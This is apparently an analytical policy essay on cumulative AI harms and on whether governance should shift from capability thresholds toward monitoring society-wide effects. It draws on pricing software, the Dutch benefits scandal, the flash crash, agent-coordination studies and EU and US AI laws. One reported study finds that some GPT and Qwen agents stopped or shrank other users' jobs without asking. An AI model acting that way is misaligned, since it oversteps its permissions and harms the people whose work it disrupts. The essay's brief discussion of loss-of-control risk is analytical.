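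Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues relied on differences between brands, since a station is more likely to adopt when its brand supports the software. Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise the results in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adoption raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by roughly 15% on average. Stations with no local competitor saw no significant increase, according to the published study. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40%, but only if every station adopted. For a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre, that rise would add about 3 cents to the price drivers pay.

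This pattern is good evidence that the software weakens competition, because software that merely predicted demand better should also help a station with no rivals. Stations that adopted it also began matching rivals' price cuts immediately, but responded no faster to price rises. Assad and colleagues could not tell whether competing stations used the same product. Nobody has direct evidence that the companies meant to collude.

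German law requires petrol stations to report their prices so that drivers can find cheap fuel. Pricing software used the same data to monitor rivals, which probably made the harm easier to cause. Economists also used the data to discover what the software was doing.

Competition law has trouble with this kind of harm because most countries forbid companies to agree on prices, but software that learns to avoid a price war involves no agreement. That gap existed before the software did, and higher petrol margins don't stop legislators from closing it. Customers can also go to court. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 American lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, and in 2025 the company agreed to a settlement with the US Justice Department. Pricing software is a fairly well-supported case of harm that depends on several systems interacting, but there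 is no sign that the harm grows over time or makes governments less able to respond.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay childcare benefits they were largely entitled to. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. An algorithm was only part of the cause, although people often describe the disaster as caused by one.

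From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain mistakes. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they had little chance of noticing that the score was unfair.

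The model influenced which families officials checked, but people and the law determined the penalties. The tax authority interpreted the law as all or nothing. A family that had received €10,000 and could not prove it had paid the last €300 of its own share could have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberately or grossly negligent, which stopped them from repaying in manageable instalments. In one notorious case, investigators stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency the families used, not because of a risk score.

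If officials had chosen applications at random, the same rules would still have ruined families, though fewer of them would have been foreign citizens. Under a more proportionate law, a family wrongly selected by the same model would usually have lost some time and perhaps a few hundred euros. The model therefore clearly explains some of the discrimination, but much less of the financial ruin.

The harm lasted for years, and it became severe because a biased model, a harsh law and deferential courts all affected the same people. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and judges had all failed to protect basic principles of the rule of law. These institutions had been failing for reasons unrelated to AI, so nobody caught the model's mistakes.

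Dutch institutions did eventually respond to the childcare benefits scandal. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and journalists, a lawyer for the parents and a few members of parliament kept investigating. The government resigned in January 2021, more than three years after the ombudsman's report. The state began paying compensation, but many parents waited much longer for their money. During a delay that long, another system could harm the same families before they have recovered from the first.

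### Automated systems that react to each other

Financial markets provide the clearest example of automated systems triggering each other. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. American regulators traced the fall partly to a fund selling about \$4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices. Its program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The fall spread to individual shares, some of which briefly traded for a cent.

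An automatic five-second trading pause helped stop the fall. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators introduced similar pauses for individual shares, which left the market better protected against another crash. The crash was a cascade, but it ended within minutes. It required no advanced AI, because the trading programs followed fairly simple rules.

Systems can fail together without reacting to each other if they share a flaw. Suppose each of three banks rejects one in ten good loan applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will reject only one good applicant in a thousand. If they use the same model, they will all reject the same one in ten. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that employers who all adopt one hiring algorithm can end up with worse staff overall, even if the algorithm is more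 accurate than the method each used before.

Language models make this more likely, because a few models now act for many people. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, asked groups of AI agents to choose between two roads. When the agents received the same traffic forecast, too many of them avoided the same road. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of 20 people given the same kind of information split almost evenly between the roads.

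In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, which partly corrected the imbalance and left the people better off. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, or 71 for the whole group. If most drivers relied on agents, though, too few people would be left to make this correction. The people who relied on agents would also face most of the delay, which an average for the whole group would not show.

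*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of giving every agent the same input. Each group had nine agents, which could finish eight jobs if at least six of them used one resource and at least two used another. The experimenters added a number to every agent's instructions. When all nine agents saw the same number, 17 of the 24 groups sent every request to the same resource and finished six jobs, and the other seven groups finished fewer. When the experimenters shuffled the same numbers so that each agent in a group saw a different one, nine groups finished all eight jobs. The agents chose each resource about as often overall in both cases, so the difference came from whether agents in the same group made the same choice.

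### When everybody has an agent

Agents that serve different people can also interfere with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with teams in which a single agent served everybody. The study used 77 simulated scenarios in four settings, and usually ran each one 20 times. In one, researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. In a third, programmers had to get their changes into a product before a deadline.

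The table shows results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other. Each figure is the share of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic, where it is the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out.

| Setting | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent for all |
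|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| Software deadline | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |

In the fourth setting, assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent fulfilled the request about twice as often as a team did.

The teams failed in different ways. In the computing setting, many agents in large teams never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the fourth setting, someone had almost always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent often ordered before the message arrived. Messaging did not reliably help. In the clinic, for all but one model, teams without messaging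 did at least as well as teams with it, probably because all the agents could read the same patient notes.

Simple changes removed much of the problem. Clearer instructions raised the score of Opus 5's clinic teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's score. Blocking orders until an agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the meal and travel runs that Opus 5 had previously failed. But each setting needed its own solution, and often nobody is in charge of places where many people's agents interact.

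The study is weak evidence about whether people would be worse off than they are now, because Paliskara and colleagues did not test human teams on the same tasks. Four people sharing a computing budget might waste most of it too. AI helped write the scenarios, and AI judges counted the false claims and unwanted interference, but nobody checked the judges against human judgement. Every run started afresh, so the study can't show whether damage carries over from one day to the next.

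### Why single harms don't amount to a cascade

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires harms to spread from one part of society to another. The flash crash spread from futures to shares but stayed within financial markets. The Dutch model's bias became much more damaging under a harsh law, but the harm stayed within one branch of government. No study described here shows, for example, that distorted news feeds made it harder to regulate prices, or that surveillance left a government less able to handle a financial crisis.

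More cases of single harms would not fill this gap, because a list of harms does not show how quickly societies repair them. But the gap is only weak evidence against a cascade, because each of these studies examined one kind of system and was not designed to detect cascades.

Researchers could test this better by finding places where one harm arrived earlier or was more severe for unrelated reasons, then measuring how well those places handled a different shock. For example, they could compare Dutch neighbourhoods that were similar before the benefits scandal but had different numbers of victims. If people in the worst-hit neighbourhoods later became less willing to vote, seek help from the state or follow public health advice in an emergency, that would be evidence that the damage had spread. If they recovered as quickly as people in the other neighbourhoods, that would suggest even a severe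 harm can stay contained.

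## Whether governance should shift from capability thresholds to cumulative effects

Governments regulate AI mainly by examining one model or one use at a time. This can catch a hiring tool that discriminates or a model that helps somebody build a weapon, but it is much less likely to catch harm that builds up across thousands of systems that are each acceptable on their own. Some people who worry about accumulated harm therefore want governments to monitor changes across society as well. Some also want to shift effort to this from preparing for AGI, though governments could add the monitoring without making that shift.

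### What triggers a rule

A capability rule applies to a model because of what it can do. Abilities are hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers usually go by how much computation the developer used to train the model. A use rule applies to what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants, however simple the software. An outcome rule applies when officials observe a change across a market or society, such as rising prices, whichever systems caused it.

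The EU's AI Act contains capability rules and use rules. If a developer trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risks. The developer must then test it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The use rules apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes software for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Companies that supply it will have to manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible.

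American states have mostly chosen capability rules. *California SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above \$500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same two figures. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted such a law, which takes effect in 2027.

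| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, powerful models | 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk uses | A listed use | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | Starts 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| EU, AI in regulated products | Use in a product such as a medical device | As for high-risk uses | Starts 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
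| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | As in California, but report within 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The EU's capability rules kept to their timetable, while its high-risk rules were delayed by a year or more. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Two European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. On 29 May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which set the new dates. By October the standards bodies had published one of the standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the EU has only postponed the problem, because it still demands too much of high-risk systems.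 If many governments come to share this view, they may weaken the high-risk rules before the rules apply.

New York has been preparing to enforce its law. The state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the fines at up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) reports that the state is also setting up a centre where more than 80 researchers will work on AI safety and independently test frontier systems.

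Congress could still override all this. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government stop the release of unsafe models. The power to stop releases would be a much stronger capability rule than any state has. In November New York's governor was still complaining that the federal government had failed to act.

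Computation is only a rough guide to ability, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. For this reason, California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year. The state laws also cover only models "designed for generality of output", which is a bigger limitation for governing narrow AI. They would not cover AlphaFold, Epic's sepsis tool or the software that guides attack drones, however much computation went into training them. Only rules on how AI is used can cover such specialised systems, and the EU's rules on use exempt military AI.

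### A harm that no single user causes

Neither kind of rule covers harm that comes from a combination of deployments. Each German petrol station was free to buy pricing software, but where two or three stations competed, margins rose only once all of them had it.

SB 53 could not apply to the pricing software because it concerns only "catastrophic risk". It defines this as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than \$1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident" in which the model helps somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. New York uses the same definition. The pricing software is not a frontier model. Even if every station asked a frontier model to set its prices instead, SB 53 would still not apply, because higher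 prices are neither an incident nor damage to property.

The total can still be large. If drivers pay 3 cents too much per litre on 10 billion litres a year, they lose €300 million a year. Their cumulative losses pass €1 billion in the fourth year, without any event that a company would have to report.

The EU's use-based rules don't help either, because their list of high-risk uses doesn't include setting petrol prices. Adding it would achieve little, since an inspector who examined one station's software would find only a program that tracks local prices and responds to them. To see the harm, the inspector would have to study all the stations in a town together.

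The EU's capability rules are broader than California's in one respect, because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole" and does not require a single incident. The European Commission could therefore ask the developer of a powerful model how it might contribute to an accumulated harm. But the developer sees only its own customers, so it could not easily tell what happens when those customers compete with people using another company's model.

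An outcome rule could deal with this case, and Germany already has one. Since November 2023, the German competition authority has been able to study a market and order changes if competition there has broken down in a significant and lasting way, even if no company has broken the law. It does not have to prove that the pricing software colluded. Stations must also report their prices, so the authority has the data it needs to study this market. For other kinds of accumulated harm, regulators usually lack both the data and the legal power.

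### How financial regulators watch for build-up

Banks create a similar problem. Each loan may be sensible, yet a country can borrow so much that a modest fall in house prices threatens its whole banking system. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked banks one at a time. Afterwards, many countries made an authority responsible for monitoring the system as a whole.

Bank supervisors use a tool called the countercyclical capital buffer, which makes banks build up capital during a lending boom. Supervisors compare total private borrowing, as a share of GDP, with its long-run trend. Under the international guideline, banks need no extra capital if borrowing is up to 2 percentage points above trend. The requirement then rises linearly to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets when borrowing is 10 points above trend. At 6 points above trend, banks would need an extra 1.25%. Supervisors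 can depart from the formula if they think it is misleading.

This rule combines a measure, a threshold and an authority that can act. The Bank of England sets the buffer, and in March 2020 it cut the rate from 1% to zero so banks could keep lending during the pandemic. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU financial system, can only issue warnings and recommendations. An AI monitor with no more power than that might see a problem coming and be unable to act.

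For AI, the measure and the threshold are the harder parts to define. Economists could test the borrowing measure against dozens of past banking crises, and it still gives false alarms. Accumulated AI harms have never caused a collapse, so a measure of them can't be tested this way. Regulators can also miss crises in a field they know well, as American supervisors did in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed within days of a run by its depositors.

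### Sector monitors and resilience

Kasirzadeh makes the comparison with financial regulators only briefly, but she builds a proposal around it. She complains that people who study discrimination, catastrophic misuse and extinction use separate frameworks, so nobody is responsible for harms that cross from one area to another. She wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data about emerging patterns. A central body would oversee the development of advanced AI, with international monitoring, strict rules for developers and emergency plans, much as governments try to control nuclear weapons.

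Kasirzadeh says much less about how the network would work than about the central part of this plan, which is closer to existing capability rules. She leaves open how to tell when disruptions become critical, so sector monitors could share a lot of data and still not know when to raise an alarm.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely less on detecting a threshold. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay they make resilience the main approach to catastrophic risk, and treat reducing uncertainty as an important aim of policy in its own right. A society that can absorb many kinds of shock doesn't have to predict which one will come. They sort their proposals into four groups:

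- **Protecting society in general**, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond**, with research on AI risks, transparency from developers and more technical experts in government.
- **Defences that help however AI develops**, such as early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for people who defend computer networks.
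- **Defences that suit a world where AI is a normal technology**, such as open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one. They admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

The last group shows that resilience is not a neutral compromise between the camps. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do much more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for instance by increasing inequality. Kapoor and colleagues, whose new research group also prioritizes resilience, expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on keeping them from people who would misuse them. They plan to measure specific benefits and harms of AI, including job disruption.

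Resilience is easier to endorse than to check. A hospital can claim to be resilient because it has a written plan for working without its software. A better test would be to switch the software off for a day and count how many patients wait longer.

### What officials could measure, and who could act

Neither Kasirzadeh nor Narayanan and Kapoor specify a full set of measures, but the systems already in use suggest some.

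| Possible change | What to measure | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker price competition | Margins where all rivals use pricing software, compared with similar markets where they don't | Competition authorities |
| Feeds that shift opinion or displace news | Effects of changing the ranking for randomly chosen users | The European Commission, under its rules for large platforms |
| Unfair decisions about benefits | Share of decisions reversed on appeal, by group, and the time taken to correct them | Ombudsmen, data protection authorities, courts |
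| Loss of skills | How many radiologists can still read scans well without AI | Health ministries, professional bodies |
| Dependence on one supplier | Share of hospitals or banks that use the same model, and how long switching takes | Financial and infrastructure regulators |

Several of these powers already exist. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess each year whether their design, including their ranking algorithms, harms elections or public debate. EU financial supervisors also identify technology suppliers that too many banks depend on. Their first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Regulators could add AI models to such work before anyone has a general theory of how societies collapse.

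Nobody is responsible for looking at effects across sectors. If the same families were losing benefits because of one system and paying higher rents because of another, two agencies would each see half of the problem. A small central team could ask the sector regulators for a few comparable figures every year and look for places where several had worsened together. The team would not need the power to regulate AI, but it should be able to require an agency to respond publicly to its findings.

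Measuring society can also do harm, because tracking how individuals' beliefs or social lives change would require the sort of surveillance that the monitors are supposed to warn about. Anonymous samples and random tests on platforms would usually be enough, because the aim is to detect changes in groups.

### Whether effort should move

One argument for moving effort towards cumulative harms is that many of them are already happening, so researchers can measure them, find out which remedies work and correct mistakes. Much work on AGI, by contrast, concerns systems that don't exist yet. Present harms are also near certain, even if each is fairly small, and the law covers them badly. By January 2027, California and New York will both require reports on frontier models, while the EU's rules for high-risk uses will still be almost a year away.

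Opponents answer that loss of control may be irreversible, whereas a government can refund overpaid benefits or break up a cartel years later. Christiano sees a high risk of takeover within three years, and a new monitoring agency might spend most of that time hiring staff and agreeing on definitions. Legislatures can act faster when a rule affects only a few companies. SB 53 took about a year from its introduction to its start date, while the AI Act will have taken seven years from the Commission's proposal to full effect.

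Opponents also argue that ordinary harms already have regulators, which is partly true. California barred Waymo from freeways soon after its cars had driven into a construction closure. But the Dutch benefits scandal went on for years, even though an ombudsman, a data protection authority and several courts had some responsibility for oversight. Existing agencies seem to do better when one company causes a visible problem than when the harm is spread over several institutions. That is a reason to address the harms that fall between agencies without duplicating the agencies' work.

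Kasirzadeh says that the way social risks compound deserves as much attention as the ways a superintelligence could fail. Her argument supports giving it more attention than it had received, but doesn't show why the two should get equal shares. The right split depends on what additional effort would achieve in each area.

### Where ten more teams should go

Suppose a government can fund ten extra teams for ten years. Without them, it expects cumulative harms to total 100 points over that time. It also estimates a 2% chance of losing control of an AI, which would cause 3,000 points of harm, so the expected harm is 60 points. Each team removes 20% of the expected harm that remains in its area. The first team on cumulative harms prevents 20 points of harm, the second 16 and the third 12.8. The first team on loss of control prevents 12.

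If the government sends each team where it saves the most, six teams work on cumulative harms and four on loss of control. The other rows of the table change one or two assumptions.

| Assumptions | Teams on cumulative harms | Teams on loss of control |
|---|---:|---:|
| As above | 6 | 4 |
| Loss of control is five times as likely within the ten years | 3 | 7 |
| Loss of control costs ten times as much because it is irreversible | 1 | 9 |
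| It costs ten times as much, but each team removes only 1% of the remaining risk | 6 | 4 |
| As in the first row, but each team on cumulative harms removes only 5% because regulators have done the easy work | 5 | 5 |

Shorter timelines, shown in the second row, move three of the ten teams in this example even though a loss of control would be no worse. Treating the loss as irreversible moves even more. But the fourth row cancels that effect, because a huge risk is a poor reason to hire people who can do almost nothing about it. Much of the disagreement is about how much extra teams would achieve, which depends on whether present research will carry over to future AI or future systems will be very different.

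Each row divides the teams because returns diminish. If every team achieved as much as the one before, all ten should go to the area with the larger saving. But when each added team achieves less, an area that few people work on can deserve the next team even if it is the less serious problem overall.

The division can still disappear if the stakes of one risk are far higher than those of the other. Ord counts the loss of humanity's whole future as part of an existential catastrophe. If that made the harm a thousand times larger than in the first row, the expected harm would be 60,000 points, and a team would do better working on loss of control if it removed more than one three-thousandth of the risk. People who reason this way will want all ten teams there, and better statistics on social media or petrol prices won't change their minds. They might reconsider if cumulative harms could also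 destroy that future, as Kasirzadeh thinks, but then the probability of permanent collapse would matter much more than the harms people can measure now.

The example leaves out which work should come first. If the danger of losing control is three years away, work on it can't wait, while postponing work on most cumulative harms means three more years of those harms. This favours working on loss of control first, except where waiting would make a cumulative harm hard to reverse, as it might with surveillance or the training of radiologists. If the danger is twenty years away, a government could start with cumulative harms and move people to loss of control later, when it knows more about the systems it has to control.

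Nobody knows the true numbers, and reasonable people's estimates of the most important ones differ by large factors. This uncertainty gives little reason to move most of the existing effort in either direction. But so few people study accumulation that there is a fairly good reason to fund the first few teams working on it, unless one counts the future as heavily as Ord does.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

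Many people treat the two concerns as rivals. In a 2023 interview that Kasirzadeh cites, Hinton said his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a *Nature* editorial published that June, took the opposite side and argued that talk of extinction suits technology companies and gets in the way of regulating the harm AI already does.

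Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, people were much more concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation than about extinction.

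This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. But it has little bearing on money and political attention, which are clearly limited to some extent. A committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on benefit fraud software. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of years of news coverage.

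Legislatures and agencies offer mixed evidence on whether attention to catastrophic risk crowds out regulation of present harms. California passed SB 53 in 2025 and within weeks also enacted laws on companion chatbots and on pricing algorithms that competitors share, so its attention to catastrophic risk evidently didn't stop it from regulating present harms. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government wanted to concentrate on crime and national security, so talk of extinction may have had little to do with the change. Missing standards explain the EU's delay to its high-risk rules more simply than crowding out does, although the EU did not delay its rules for powerful models.

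A proper test would track how much governments and foundations spent on each kind of risk before and after public discussion of extinction surged in 2023, and compare countries where it surged more with countries where it surged less. If spending on present harms fell or grew more slowly where extinction got more attention, that would support the critics' claim, whatever opinion surveys show.

### Measures that serve both aims, and measures that force a choice

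Incident reporting could serve both aims with little extra work. California and New York already let the offices that receive reports share them with other agencies. Companies must report only critical safety incidents, so a sector regulator would learn nothing about pricing or benefits from these reports. The states could also ask large developers for yearly totals showing how much customers use their models in areas such as lending, hiring and health care. These totals would show where many institutions depend on one model, which matters both for accumulated harm and for what a misaligned model could reach. New York has put its office inside the state's financial regulator, whose staff should already understand why such dependence is dangerous.

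Independent testing, whistleblower protection and technical experts in government also help with both. So does being able to run hospitals, power grids and payment systems without AI for a while, because a society with working backups can more easily survive an ordinary failure or switch off an AI that seems to be misbehaving. Some research also applies to both. Kasirzadeh notes that work on making models interpretable began partly with social harms, such as unexplained decisions about people, and that researchers now use related methods to look for dangerous behaviour inside advanced models.

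Other measures help with one risk and make the other worse. Governments can supervise three companies more easily than three hundred, so people who fear a loss of control may welcome a concentrated industry. But if three models do most of a country's work, their flaws spread widely and their owners gain a great deal of power. Strict control of advanced AI could also require governments to monitor who buys chips and how they use them. The more intrusive that monitoring, the more it would add to the surveillance that worries Kasirzadeh.

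The choice is hardest for open models. Anyone can inspect them, adapt them for defence and keep using them if a company fails or raises its prices, so Narayanan and Kapoor count them as a source of resilience. But nobody can recall them if they turn out to help with cyberattacks or behave dangerously as agents. A government could test each model before release and block only those that fail. That would sacrifice little resilience while few models fail, but the loss would grow as models improve, because most of the abilities that help people defend a network also help attackers.
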